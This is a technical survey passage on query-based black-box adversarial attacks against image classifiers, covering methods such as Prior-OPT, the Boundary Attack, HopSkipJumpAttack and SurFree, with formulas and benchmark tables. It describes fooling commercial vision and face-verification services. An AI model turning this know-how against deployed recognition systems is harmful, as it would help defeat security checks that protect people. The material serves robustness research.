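Ma and colleagues add hints from a surrogate model to Sign-OPT, which turns a ray step by step to shorten its ray distance $g(\theta)$. The ideal hint would be the gradient of the surrogate's ray distance, $\hat g$. The attacker can measure $\hat g$ by binary search on the surrogate without querying the target model, but can't differentiate through the search to get the gradient.

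Let $h(\theta,\lambda)$ be the surrogate's margin at distance $\lambda$ along $\theta$: in an untargeted attack, the score of the correct label minus the highest other score. At the surrogate's boundary this margin is zero, so $h(\theta, \hat g(\theta)) = 0$. Differentiating both sides gives

$$\nabla \hat g(\theta) = -\frac{\nabla_\theta h(\theta,\lambda)}{\partial h/\partial \lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \hat g(\theta)$$

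The denominator is a single number, so one backward pass through the surrogate gives the direction of the gradient.

With $s$ surrogates, the attacker has $s$ such hints and adds $q-s$ random vectors. The Gram–Schmidt procedure turns these into perpendicular unit vectors, with $p_1,\dots,p_s$ coming from the hints and $u_1,\dots,u_{q-s}$ from the random vectors. The best estimate of $\nabla g$ that these vectors can form is the projection of $\nabla g$ onto the space they span. To compute it, the attacker needs to know how fast $g$ changes along each vector. Measuring each rate takes a binary search, while finding out only whether $g$ rises or falls takes one query.

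Prior-Sign-OPT spends one query on every vector, so a hint counts for no more than a random direction. Prior-OPT first combines the random vectors by their signs:

$$v_\perp = \sum_{i=1}^{q-s} \mathrm{sign}\big(g(\theta+\sigma u_i) - g(\theta)\big)\,u_i$$

Here $\sigma$ is a small step. Prior-OPT then scales $v_\perp$ to length one, giving $\bar v_\perp$, and measures the rate of change along it and along each hint:

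$$v^* = \sum_{i=1}^{s} \frac{g(\theta+\sigma p_i)-g(\theta)}{\sigma}\,p_i + \frac{g(\theta+\sigma \bar v_\perp)-g(\theta)}{\sigma}\,\bar v_\perp$$

A poor hint barely changes $g$, so it gets a small weight. Ma and his co-authors derive formulas for the expected cosine between each estimate and the true gradient. For a CIFAR-10 image with $q = 200$ and one surrogate, the formulas give these values:

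| Cosine of the hint with the true gradient | Sign-OPT, no hint | Prior-Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.81 |

In the last row, Prior-Sign-OPT does worse than using no hint because it gives an excellent direction the same weight as 199 nearly useless ones.

#### What the start and the hints each contribute

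In untargeted attacks, the first ray can be the best of 100 random directions or the result of an attack on the surrogate. Ma and his co-authors attack the surrogate with projected gradient descent, which repeats small gradient steps while keeping the perturbation within a limit. Targeted attacks always start from an image of the target class.

The table shows the two contributions separately, giving the mean ℓ2 distance over 1,000 ImageNet pictures after 2,000 and 10,000 queries in untargeted attacks. The later Sign-OPT figure for Inception-v4 comes from Xu and colleagues. ViT is a vision transformer, and ConViT is a transformer with some features of a convolutional network.

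| Attacked model | Surrogate | Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT, random start | Prior-OPT, surrogate start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | 21.2 / 4.75 | 7.10 / 2.16 | 3.81 / 2.11 |
| Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | 48.2 / 8.79 | 18.1 / 4.03 | 12.2 / 4.55 |
| ViT | ConViT | 25.3 / 4.57 | 11.7 / 3.75 | 6.65 / 3.51 |
| ViT | ResNet-50 | 25.3 / 4.57 | 22.7 / 5.20 | 17.8 / 5.01 |

The surrogate start helps most at small query budgets. On ResNet-101, it raised Prior-OPT's success rate after 1,000 queries from 42.0% to 94.6%, at an ℓ2 limit of about 12.3. After 10,000 queries, the two starts performed almost equally well. On Inception-v4, the surrogate start did better up to 3,000 queries and worse from 4,000 onwards, perhaps because it led the attack into a poorer local minimum.

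How long the advantage lasts depends on how quickly the attack refines its starting point. Ma and his co-authors also used the surrogate start with the Biased Boundary Attack, which refines more slowly than Prior-OPT. On ViT with a ConViT surrogate, this lowered the attack's mean distance after 10,000 queries from 8.60 to 6.48, a much larger reduction than Prior-OPT's.

### PARS-OPT: adding momentum

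PARS-OPT, from Xu and colleagues, keeps Prior-OPT's mix of hints and random vectors but changes where it estimates the gradient. Besides the current direction $\theta_t$, it maintains a momentum vector $m_t$ that accumulates past steps, and it estimates the gradient at a point between the two:

$$\tilde\theta_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,\theta_t + \alpha_t\, m_t$$

The attack then updates both $\theta_t$ and $m_t$. ARS-OPT is the same method without surrogates.

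Xu et al. prove that, for an idealised version of their method, the gap to the best direction shrinks in proportion to $1/T^2$ over $T$ rounds, compared with $(\ln T)/T$ for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that the ray distance $g(\theta)$ is smooth and convex. But $g$ depends only on the direction of $\theta$, not its length, and such a function can't be convex unless it is the same in every direction. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the speed-up in a real attack.

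In experiments on Inception-v4 with one surrogate model, PARS-OPT had a lower mean distance than Prior-OPT after 2,000 queries (14.0 compared with 18.1), but the two were close after 10,000 (3.82 and 4.03).

### When the surrogate differs from the attacked model

The gains shrink when the surrogate differs from the attacked model. Park and colleagues tested SQBA on two CIFAR-10 networks trained with adversarial examples, using ordinary networks as surrogates. After 1,000 queries, SQBA and HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on 22.5% and 22.1% of images for one network, and on 31.9% and 27.6% for the other. Park and colleagues acknowledge that SQBA performs worse whenever the surrogate's gradients differ from the attacked model's.

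The surrogate's architecture also matters. Against ViT, Prior-OPT with hints from the convolutional ResNet-50 did slightly worse than Sign-OPT after 10,000 queries (5.20 compared with 4.57). The formulas predict almost no harm from a useless hint, so the loss probably comes from factors they omit, such as the queries used for binary searches and errors in measuring $g$.

One remedy is to use several surrogates. Against Swin, another transformer, Prior-OPT with ResNet-50 alone reached a distance of 9.62 after 10,000 queries, barely better than Sign-OPT's 9.90. Adding ConViT reduced the distance to 4.90, and using five surrogates reduced it to 2.58. Four of the five were transformers, so much of the gain may come from the surrogates' similarity to Swin rather than their number.

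The random vectors are the other safeguard, because they let queries correct a misleading surrogate gradient. Ma and his co-authors removed them in targeted attacks on a third transformer, GC ViT, leaving Prior-Sign-OPT with only ResNet-50's gradient. The mean distance was 51.3 after 2,000 queries and still 51.0 after 20,000. Over the same range, Sign-OPT, which uses random vectors and no surrogate, reduced the mean distance from 42.0 to 13.2.

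A surrogate can help even when it was trained on different data from the target. CLIP learned from pairs of images and texts rather than from ImageNet's labels, and it classifies a picture by comparing it with a text prompt for each class. In untargeted attacks on CLIP, after 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT succeeded on 19.4% of pictures, Prior-OPT with ResNet-50 on 51.4%, and Prior-OPT with five ImageNet surrogates on 89.8%. The test used only pictures that CLIP and all five surrogates classified correctly before the attack.

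### Comparisons with attacks that have no surrogate

A query budget doesn't include the information an attacker gets from a surrogate model. Trained networks for ImageNet classes are free to download, but an attacker may find nothing comparable for a private system with its own labels. Using a surrogate also takes extra computation, though this is a smaller obstacle than finding one. On ResNet-101, 10,000 queries took 112 seconds with Sign-OPT and 342 seconds with Prior-OPT, which uses a surrogate.

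Sign-OPT is also a weak opponent. Xu and his co-authors tested a stronger one, ARS-OPT-S, which has no surrogate and draws its random vectors from a space of 56 by 56 pixels instead of the full image. These are its mean ℓ2 distances after 2,000 and 10,000 untargeted queries:

| Attack | Surrogates | Inception-v4 | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARS-OPT | none | 46.6 / 9.30 | 41.9 / 7.21 |
| ARS-OPT-S | none | 25.0 / 3.92 | 23.0 / 3.99 |
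| PARS-OPT | one | 14.0 / 3.82 | 29.3 / 5.01 |
| PARS-OPT | two | 9.91 / 3.05 | 12.7 / 3.23 |

On Swin, ARS-OPT-S, which uses no surrogate, did better at both query budgets than PARS-OPT with ResNet-50 as its only surrogate. With two surrogates, PARS-OPT was well ahead after 2,000 queries, but its lead was under 1 by 10,000 queries.

In targeted attacks with large budgets, ARS-OPT-S did clearly best. After 20,000 queries, its mean distance was 7.38 on Inception-v4 and 3.79 on Swin, compared with 12.3 and 6.90 for PARS-OPT with two surrogates. Surrogate hints are harder to use in targeted attacks because the ray that reaches the target class in the attacked model may not reach it in the surrogate. Prior-OPT then uses whichever wrong label the surrogate gives a little further along the ray, so the hint may be about the boundary of a different class.

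## Moving a point along the decision boundary

A binary search moves the starting point to the decision boundary, but the point is usually still far from the original input. The attack then moves it along the boundary to get closer. The Boundary Attack does this with random steps, and evolutionary attacks also record which random steps worked. HopSkipJumpAttack uses many labels to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

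### A random walk

Let $\tilde{x}$ be the current point and $D$ its ℓ2 distance from the original $x$. Each round of the Boundary Attack starts with a sideways move. The attacker draws a Gaussian random vector, scales it to length $\delta D$, adds it to $\tilde{x}$, and projects the result back onto the sphere of radius $D$ around the original, so the distance doesn't change. If the picture keeps the wanted label, the attacker takes a step of length $\varepsilon D$ straight towards the original and queries again. The attacker discards any move that loses the label.

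Brendel and colleagues adjust both step sizes during the attack. On a flat boundary, half of all sideways moves end on the wanted side. A success rate well below half suggests that the sideways step $\delta$ is long enough for the boundary's curvature to matter, so the attack reduces $\delta$. If the rate is half or higher, it increases $\delta$. It adjusts the inward step $\varepsilon$ in the same way, based on how often inward steps succeed, and has converged when $\varepsilon$ reaches zero.

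The flat CIFAR-10 example shows why this takes so long. Suppose the nearest boundary point is at $r = 0.2$, the current point is at $D = 2$, and $\delta = 0.01$. A successful sideways move typically leaves the point $0.01D/\sqrt{n}$, or $0.00018D$, from the boundary. Moving inwards reduces this clearance at a rate of $r/D = 0.1$, so the attack can move inwards by about $0.0018D$, or 0.18% of the distance to the original, before it reaches the boundary. On ImageNet the figure is 0.026%. The steps also get smaller as the attack progresses, because the line to the original meets the boundary at an angle closer to 90°.

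On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack needed an average of 1.2 million queries to converge, measured on 20 images. The white-box Carlini–Wagner attack needed 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes, and DeepFool, also white-box, needed about 7 forward and 37 backward. The Boundary Attack's final perturbations were smaller than Carlini–Wagner's and only slightly larger than DeepFool's. Most of its queries go into improvements too small to see. Brendel and colleagues found that far fewer queries were enough to make the change almost imperceptible, about 10,000 in their dalmatian example.

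### Smoother random steps

The Boundary Attack draws each pixel's change independently, although neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be alike. In *Guessing Smart*, Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) introduced the Biased Boundary Attack, which keeps the same walk but draws its sideways steps from Perlin noise, a computer graphics method that produces smooth, cloud-like patterns.

Whether smooth steps help depends on the direction $w$ that points straight at the boundary. Suppose the smooth patterns span $m$ of the $n$ dimensions and contain a share $\rho$ of the length of $w$. A random smooth step of length one has a typical component of $\rho/\sqrt{m}$ along $w$, compared with $1/\sqrt{n}$ for an ordinary random step. Smooth steps are better if $\rho^2$ exceeds $m/n$. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) applies the same idea by drawing noise only from the low frequencies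 of the discrete cosine transform. It attributes the speed-up to a higher density of adversarial directions among these patterns, so fewer steps lose the label.

Brunner and colleagues added two more biases. One is a mask that scales each pixel's change by how much the current picture still differs from the original there, so the attack doesn't disturb areas that already match. The other mixes in the gradient of a surrogate model. They tested every combination in targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, counting an attack as successful if its result was within an ℓ2 distance of 25.89 from the original. For their 299 by 299 pictures, that equals a change of 0.05 in every pixel value. The table gives success rates in percent.

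| Biases | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 17 | 33 |
| Smooth noise | 8 | 31 | 57 |
| Mask | 4 | 22 | 44 |
| Surrogate | 6 | 19 | 38 |
| Smooth noise and mask | 9 | 46 | 80 |
| Smooth noise and surrogate | 8 | 32 | 60 |
| Mask and surrogate | 6 | 26 | 49 |
| All three | 10 | 48 | 85 |

Smooth noise gives the largest gain alone, and combining it with the mask gives more than the sum of their individual gains. The surrogate's contribution is doubtful, since adding it to the other two biases raised the success rate by 5 points after 15,000 queries but lowered it by 3 points after 10,000. The surrogate was also a poor match for the attacked network, because a pure transfer attack with it succeeded on only 9% of pictures.

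Part of the improvement over the original attack may come from the step sizes. Brunner and colleagues used $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.002$, while the original code suggests 0.01 for both. In the flat model, longer sideways steps and shorter inward ones make the point more likely to have enough clearance to move inwards. They also found the original success statistics too noisy for runs under 15,000 queries. Their version shrinks both steps after each failure and restores them after a success.

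Smooth noise also helped against defended models. In the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, attackers had 1,000 queries per picture against the five best submitted defences. The biased attack, which here combined smooth noise with surrogate gradients, took second place. Its median ℓ2 distance in targeted attacks was 9.5, compared with 20.2 for the unbiased version.

A walk of this kind can use any yes-or-no test of the model's output. To make Google's Cloud Vision service label a person as a bear, Brunner and colleagues required the top label to contain the word "bear", so "grizzly bear" also counted, and ruled out labels such as "face" and "person". The attack took 346 queries, though the perturbation was still visible.

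### A search that remembers what worked

The Boundary Attack uses a successful step only as the starting point for the next one. *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2019) uses an evolutionary method that also records which parts of the picture the successful steps changed. The method is a simplified form of covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES). In each round, it mutates one parent picture to produce one child and keeps the better of the two.

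The attack minimises the distance to the original, with an infinite penalty for any picture that has the wrong label:

$$L(\tilde{x}) = \begin{cases} \|\tilde{x} - x\|_2 & \text{if } \tilde{x} \text{ has the wanted label} \\ +\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The face pictures have 112 by 112 pixels and three colour channels, or 37,632 values, but the search uses a coarser grid of 45 by 45 by 3, or 6,075 values. To produce a child, the attack draws a random number with variance $\sigma^2 c_i$ for each grid value $i$. It keeps a twentieth of these numbers, favouring those with larger $c_i$, and sets the rest to zero. It then enlarges the grid to full size by interpolation and adds the result to the parent, along with a small step towards the original, $\mu(x - \tilde{x})$.

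Without that pull, the child would almost never be closer to the original, because a random vector in so many dimensions is nearly at right angles to the line between the two pictures. The attack adjusts $\mu$ so that about one child in five succeeds, raising it to pull harder when more succeed and lowering it when too many children lose the label.

The attack updates its memory only after a success. If $z$ is the random vector behind the successful child, the updates are

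$$p \leftarrow (1-c_c)\,p + \sqrt{c_c(2-c_c)}\;\frac{z}{\sigma}, \qquad c_i \leftarrow (1-c_{\text{cov}})\,c_i + c_{\text{cov}}\,p_i^2$$

The vector $p$ is a running average of successful steps that gives older steps less weight. Grid values with a large entry in $p$ get a larger variance, so later children change them more. A full covariance matrix would also record which values should change together, but it would have 37 million entries, so Dong and colleagues keep only the diagonal.

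This memory takes the place of a gradient but holds less information. Because the update squares $p_i$, the memory records where changes tend to work but not whether a value should go up or down. It also builds up slowly. If $c_{\text{cov}} = 0.001$ and one query in five succeeds, the initial value still accounts for 82% of each $c_i$ after 1,000 queries.

Tests on SphereFace, a face recognition network, suggest that the memory matters less than the coarse grid. After 10,000 queries with neither, the typical change per pixel value was 4.1 on a scale of 0 to 255. Adapting the variances reduced it to 4.0, and using them to choose which values to change reduced it to 3.3. The complete method, which adds the coarse grid, reduced it to 1.5. But a 15 by 15 grid was too coarse and left relatively large perturbations.

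The table compares the attack with two earlier ones on ArcFace, another face recognition network. Each attack altered one of two photographs of the same person until the network no longer matched them. Dong and colleagues report mean squared errors over 500 pairs, converted here to the typical change per pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
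| Boundary Attack | 40 | 32 | 10 | 1.2 |
| Opt | 31 | 19 | 13 | 2.5 |
| Evolutionary | 13 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

The evolutionary attack's advantage over the Boundary Attack is largest at 5,000 queries and nearly gone by 100,000. At 5,000 queries, its perturbations were five or six times smaller. The paper's figure of "about 30 times smaller" for that query count refers to squared error.

Making the network match photographs of two different people was no harder, with a change of 12 steps after 1,000 queries. The network answers only "same" or "different", so the search can't run into a third label. When the network chose among 500 people, making it pick a particular wrong person took a larger change (2.4 steps after 10,000 queries) than making it pick any wrong person (1.9 steps).

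The attack also worked on a commercial face verification service from Tencent. On ten pairs of photographs, with a limit of 10,000 queries, its typical change was 13 steps, compared with 33 for each of the other two attacks.

The method still needs a valid starting point, and Dong and colleagues choose it the same way the Boundary Attack does. Without a valid starting point, the parent and nearly every child have infinite loss, so no child counts as an improvement and the memory is never updated.

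### Evolving a mask of changed pixels

An evolutionary search can also minimise the number of changed pixels, however much each one changes. This number is called the ℓ0 distance. Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2022), in *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models*, reduced the problem to a choice of pixels. Their attack, SparseEvo, takes every new colour from the starting image $x'$. A candidate is then just a mask $v$ with one entry per pixel:

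$$\tilde{x}_i = \begin{cases} x'_i & \text{if } v_i = 1 \\ x_i & \text{if } v_i = 0 \end{cases}$$

For a 224 by 224 picture, the mask has 50,176 entries. SparseEvo keeps a population of masks. In each round, it combines the best mask with two others chosen at random, then mutates the result by changing a small fraction of the entries that are 1. It builds the corresponding picture, queries the model and computes a fitness score from the picture and its label. The new mask replaces the worst one in the population if it scores better.

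Here the attacker compares masks instead of following a gradient. Changing one pixel seldom changes the label, but the attacker can always count the changed pixels and, among masks that keep the label, prefer one that changes fewer. This works only if some mask produces the label. The all-ones mask does, because it reproduces the starting image exactly. If the starting image had the wrong label, there might be no successful mask to select.

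In one example, SparseEvo changed 78 pixels in a picture of a traffic light, and the network labelled it a street sign. Vo and colleagues report that SparseEvo needed significantly fewer queries than Pointwise, an earlier attack. *RLGPA* (2026) describes Pointwise as greedily restoring original pixel values as long as the wrong label holds.

Fixing the colours shrinks the search but limits what it can find, since every changed pixel takes its colour from the starting image. The masks also don't keep the changed pixels together. *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (2023) instead evolves pairs of corner-like key points, so that each candidate defines a connected patch.

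### Estimating which way the boundary faces

HopSkipJumpAttack also takes random steps, but it doesn't move after each one. It first collects the labels of $B$ steps from the same boundary point and combines them into one direction:

$$v = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(\tilde{x} + \delta u_b)\,u_b$$

Each $u_b$ is a random unit vector, and $\delta$ is now the absolute length of the step. The sum adds the directions whose steps keep the wanted label ($\phi = 1$) and subtracts those whose steps lose it ($\phi = -1$). Every term therefore points towards the wanted side of the boundary, while the components parallel to the boundary are random and tend to cancel.

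#### How accurate the estimate is

On a flat boundary we can calculate the accuracy. Each term adds $|w \cdot u_b|$ in the direction $w$, which now points straight into the wanted region. The average of this is $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$. The parallel components add up to a random vector whose length, after dividing by $B$, is about $1/\sqrt{B}$. The expected cosine between $v$ and $w$ is therefore about

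$$\sqrt{\frac{2B}{2B + \pi n}}$$

With $B = 100$, the cosine is 0.14 for a CIFAR-10 image ($n = 3{,}072$) and 0.02 for an ImageNet image ($n = 150{,}528$). Reaching a cosine of 0.7 in a single batch would take about 4,800 queries on CIFAR-10 and 236,000 on ImageNet.

An estimate with a cosine of 0.02 is still useful if the current direction is worse, and a random starting direction on ImageNet typically has a cosine of only 0.0026 with $w$. In the flat model, an estimate from 100 labels cuts the current distance to about a sixth if the first step is as long as that distance. The reduction is the same on CIFAR-10 because both cosines are proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The ImageNet attack remains at a disadvantage because its random start was seven times as far away as the CIFAR-10 start, relative to the distance to the nearest boundary point.

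Chen and colleagues say that the Boundary Attack is inefficient partly because it throws away failed steps. In the flat model, if the Boundary Attack accepts 50 of 100 sideways steps on CIFAR-10, they add up to a move with a cosine of about 0.10. HopSkipJumpAttack gets 0.14 from the same 100 labels, and the Boundary Attack would need about 200 to match that. The difference between the two attacks' results is larger than this, so much of HopSkipJumpAttack's advantage probably comes from taking one long step after the estimate.

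#### Why the point has to be at the boundary

If the point lies too far inside the adversarial region, all $B$ steps keep the label. The estimate is then the plain average of $B$ random vectors, which has nothing to do with the boundary. Chen and colleagues reduce this error by subtracting the average label $\bar\phi$ from each label:

$$\hat{v} = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \big(\phi(\tilde{x} + \delta u_b) - \bar\phi\big)\,u_b$$

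When 98 steps keep the label and 2 lose it, each of the 2 rare answers gets far more weight than each of the other 98. When all the labels agree, the estimate is zero, which gives the attack no direction but doesn't send it the wrong way. The table gives the expected cosine on CIFAR-10 with $B = 100$, again for a flat boundary.

| Share of steps that lose the label | Without the correction | With it |
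|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 16% | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 2.3% | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The middle row corresponds to the greatest distance from the boundary that HopSkipJumpAttack's binary search allows, so in the flat model the attack should lose little accuracy.

A longer step $\delta$ reduces the error from the point being off the boundary but increases the error from the boundary's curvature. Chen and colleagues proved that the average estimate approaches the true direction as $\delta$ shrinks to zero, provided the point is exactly on the boundary. Since a binary search never gets it exactly there, they use steps of length $D/n$. They tested step lengths from a hundredth of their choice to a hundred times it on a CIFAR-10 network. Their choice gave the highest average cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient, although the formula they give for that experiment is ten times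 the one in the algorithm. The correction helped most when the step length was poorly chosen.

#### The step and the return

After estimating a direction in round $t$, the attack moves the point a distance of $D/\sqrt{t}$ along it. If the point loses the label, the attack halves the step until the label comes back. A binary search towards the original then returns the point to the boundary, and the next round begins. The batch size grows as $100\sqrt{t}$, so later estimates are more accurate. At this rate, 1,000 queries are enough for only about five rounds.

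Chen and colleagues based the step length on a convergence theorem, but the theorem doesn't quite cover it. The theorem applies to steps of $D/t^q$ with $q$ strictly between one half and one, while the attack uses exactly one half, and it assumes that the attacker knows the true gradient. Even then, it guarantees only that the attack converges to a point where small moves along the boundary bring no further improvement, which may not be the nearest adversarial example. The choice has better support from their experiments on CIFAR-10, where it gave the smallest distances of the step-length rules they tried.

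Their 2019 comparison shows how much the method improved on earlier attacks. The table gives median ℓ2 distances after 1,000 and 20,000 queries. The CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks are ResNets.

| Dataset and goal | Boundary Attack | Opt | HopSkipJumpAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 6.14 / 1.50 | 6.79 / 2.07 | 2.46 / 1.48 |
| MNIST, targeted | 5.41 / 1.98 | 4.84 / 2.49 | 3.26 / 1.96 |
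| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 2.78 / 0.27 | 2.07 / 0.29 | 0.56 / 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 7.83 / 0.59 | 8.21 / 1.06 | 2.53 / 0.21 |
| CIFAR-100, untargeted | 1.34 / 0.10 | 1.20 / 0.14 | 0.20 / 0.06 |
| CIFAR-100, targeted | 9.30 / 1.61 | 12.43 / 4.06 | 6.12 / 0.29 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 36.86 / 2.71 | 33.60 / 5.26 | 9.75 / 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 87.49 / 40.92 | 84.38 / 53.78 | 71.99 / 10.95 |

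On MNIST, which has the smallest images, the Boundary Attack had caught up with HopSkipJumpAttack by 20,000 queries. On ImageNet, HopSkipJumpAttack's adversarial images were still about three to four times closer to the originals than the Boundary Attack's, and HopSkipJumpAttack had not converged even after 25,000 queries. Chen and colleagues suspected that the number of queries needed depends on the input size, which fits the calculation for a flat boundary.

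### Estimates in fewer dimensions

Given the formula for the cosine, one improvement is to make $n$ smaller. QEBA (2020), a successor to HopSkipJumpAttack, does this by drawing its random steps from a subspace of $m$ dimensions instead of from the whole image. One version enlarges small random images, another uses only low frequencies, and a third uses the main patterns of variation in gradients computed on surrogate models.

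If the subspace contains a share $\rho$ of the length of $w$, the expected cosine becomes about

$$\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{2B}{2B + \pi m}}$$

For an ImageNet picture and random steps enlarged from 56 by 56 pixels, $m = 9{,}408$. With $B = 100$, the cosine is $0.082\rho$, compared with 0.02 in the full space. The smaller space gives a better estimate if $\rho$ is above about a quarter, so it needs to contain only about a sixteenth of the squared length of $w$.

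The restriction can make the final perturbation larger. An attack that moves only within the subspace can't use the part of $w$ outside it, so on a flat boundary the nearest point it can reach is at a distance of about $r/\rho$ instead of $r$. With $\rho = 0.5$, the estimates are twice as accurate as in the full space, but the final perturbation is up to twice as large as necessary. Dong and colleagues found the same trade-off with their 15 by 15 grid, which sped up the search but left larger perturbations.

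### Using the shape of the boundary

Even with a good direction, the attack must choose how far to move. In the flat CIFAR-10 example with $r = 0.2$, suppose the current distance is 2 and the estimate has a cosine of 0.14. HopSkipJumpAttack's first step has length 2 and reduces the distance to 1.17. This is nearly optimal, since the best point in the plane through the original, the current point and the estimated direction is at distance 1.16. By the tenth round, the step is only about a third as long relative to the distance, so the same estimate would reduce the distance from 2 to only 1.45.

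The Tangent Attack, from 2021, chooses a step of fixed length that turns the line from the original as far as possible towards the nearest part of the boundary. It places a half-ball around the current point, on the adversarial side of the boundary, and draws a line from the original that just touches it. The new adversarial example is the point where this line crosses the boundary. If the estimate were exact and the step had length 1, HopSkipJumpAttack would reach a distance of 0.39 in the example and the Tangent Attack 0.34. A second version replaces the half-ball with half an ellipsoid for curved boundaries. The practical gain seems small, since the Tangent Attack had about the same success rates as HopSkipJumpAttack in the targeted ℓ∞ tests by Yuan and colleagues.

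Searching along a circle removes the need to choose a step length. The circle's diameter is the line from the original to the current boundary point, so every other point on the circle is closer to the original than the current point is. If the boundary is flat, the circle also passes through the nearest boundary point in its plane, because the lines from that point to the two ends of the diameter meet at a right angle.

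SurFree, also from 2021, uses this circle without estimating a gradient. It picks a random direction at right angles to the current one and searches for a closer boundary point along the circle in the plane of the two directions. A random plane contains little of $w$, so each improvement is small. In the example, one plane shortens the distance by about 1.6%, and SurFree needs about 63 planes to match an estimate from 100 labels. At two queries per plane, that is about 126 queries, roughly what HopSkipJumpAttack uses in its first round. On a flat boundary, SurFree is no more efficient overall, but it starts making progress at once instead of after 100 queries. This fits the SurFree paper's report that the attack's advantage is greatest with a few hundred to a thousand queries.

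*Triangle Attack* (2021) also works in random planes but doesn't require the current point to be on the boundary. Two corners of the triangle are the original input and the current adversarial example. The attack adjusts one angle from round to round and searches over the other until the third corner has the wanted label, then continues from there.

CGBA combines the circle with an estimated direction. It searches in the plane that contains the original, the current point and the estimated direction, and this plane usually contains a much larger component of $w$ than a random plane does. CGBA then searches along a semicircle in this plane instead of taking a step and returning to the boundary. This is safer on curved boundaries, because HopSkipJumpAttack's long step can leave a narrow adversarial region and then has to be halved. The semicircle always crosses the boundary because it ends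 at the original, as the straight line in a binary search does. This matters most for targeted attacks, where Reza and colleagues found narrow, sharply curved adversarial regions.

TtBA (2025) searches between the current direction and the estimated one. It first finds a mixture of the two, called the bridge, whose ray reaches the boundary at the same distance as the current ray. It then gives the estimated direction two thirds of the weight it had in the bridge. On a flat boundary, the best direction would lie halfway between the current ray and the bridge, measured by angle. The two-thirds rule comes from experiments, so it may not suit every model. TtBA also checks whether the attack is stuck in a local minimum and, if so, tries to escape.

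### Models whose labels are random

All of these searches assume the model always gives the same picture the same label. Some defences break this assumption by adding random noise to the input or the network. Using MNIST, Chen and colleagues tested one such defence, a classifier that takes a majority vote over randomly shifted copies of the picture. HopSkipJumpAttack became unstable because its binary search couldn't locate the boundary reliably, so they stopped the search earlier, once the remaining interval was 1% of the line. With this change, the attack succeeded on 93% of images after 2,000 queries, at an ℓ2 limit of 3.

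Wrong answers from the model harm the binary search much more than the gradient estimate. If each query independently has a 5% chance of a wrong answer, the 18 queries of a CIFAR-10 search are all correct only 40% of the time, and one early error can send the search permanently into the wrong half of the line. In the gradient estimate, a wrong answer only cancels a right one, so about 123 noisy labels give the same accuracy as 100 reliable ones.

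Repeating each query three times and taking the majority raises the chance of an error-free search to 88%, but takes 54 queries. This works less well near the boundary, where a randomised model may return either of two labels with almost equal probability, and the last steps of the search depend on queries there.

PopSkipJump, published by Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause in 2021, adapts HopSkipJumpAttack to models that return noisy labels. It keeps a probability for every possible position of the boundary along the line and updates these probabilities after each query, instead of discarding half of the line. It chooses each next query to give the most expected information. It also uses larger batches for the gradient estimate when there is more noise, aiming to match the accuracy HopSkipJumpAttack would have without noise. As the noise disappears, the number of queries falls to about what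 HopSkipJumpAttack uses. Simon-Gabriel et al. tested PopSkipJump on several randomised defences and concluded that the defences added almost no robustness, although the attacker needs more queries as the labels become noisier.

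## Turning a ray towards the nearest part of the boundary

An attacker can turn a ray that starts at the original image so that its ray distance $g(\theta)$ gets smaller. Each ray that reaches the adversarial region gives one boundary point, so this search can end at the same point as a search that moves along the boundary. Some ray attacks estimate the gradient of $g$ and use it to reduce $g$. Others use only sign directions, which suit the ℓ∞ distance, and flip the direction's signs for whole blocks of pixels at a time.

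### Measuring the slope

For a flat boundary, the gradient of $g$ shows which way to turn. If $\theta$ has length one and $w$ is the unit vector that points straight at the boundary, then

$$\nabla g(\theta) = -\frac{r}{(w\cdot\theta)^2}\,\big(w - (w\cdot\theta)\,\theta\big)$$

The term in the large brackets is the part of $w$ perpendicular to the ray. Moving against the gradient therefore turns the ray towards the nearest boundary point.

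Opt, the attack by Cheng and colleagues, estimates this gradient by turning the ray slightly in random directions and measuring how much the distance changes:

$$\widehat{\nabla g}(\theta) = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{g(\theta+\sigma u_i)-g(\theta)}{\sigma}\,u_i$$

Each $u_i$ is a random Gaussian vector, and $\sigma$ is 0.005. The estimate from a single random vector is very noisy, so Opt averages the estimates from $q = 20$ vectors. It then turns the ray in the direction opposite to the averaged estimate and uses a line search to decide how far.

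The line search takes extra queries, but no fixed step size would suit the whole attack, because the gradient's length changes too much. In the flat CIFAR-10 example, where the boundary is at $r = 0.2$, the length is about 20 when the ray's cosine with $w$ is 0.1 and 0.7 when the cosine is 0.5.

Opt uses most of its queries to measure distances. For each random vector, it needs at least two queries to find a 1% interval that contains the boundary. Narrowing that interval to a thousandth of its width takes ten more, so 20 vectors take at least 240 queries. With $q$ random vectors and $n$ input dimensions, the gradient estimate's expected cosine with the true gradient is about $\sqrt{q/(q+n)}$, or 0.08 for 20 vectors on CIFAR-10. If the ray distance is 2, the best turn towards this estimate reduces the distance to about 1.56.

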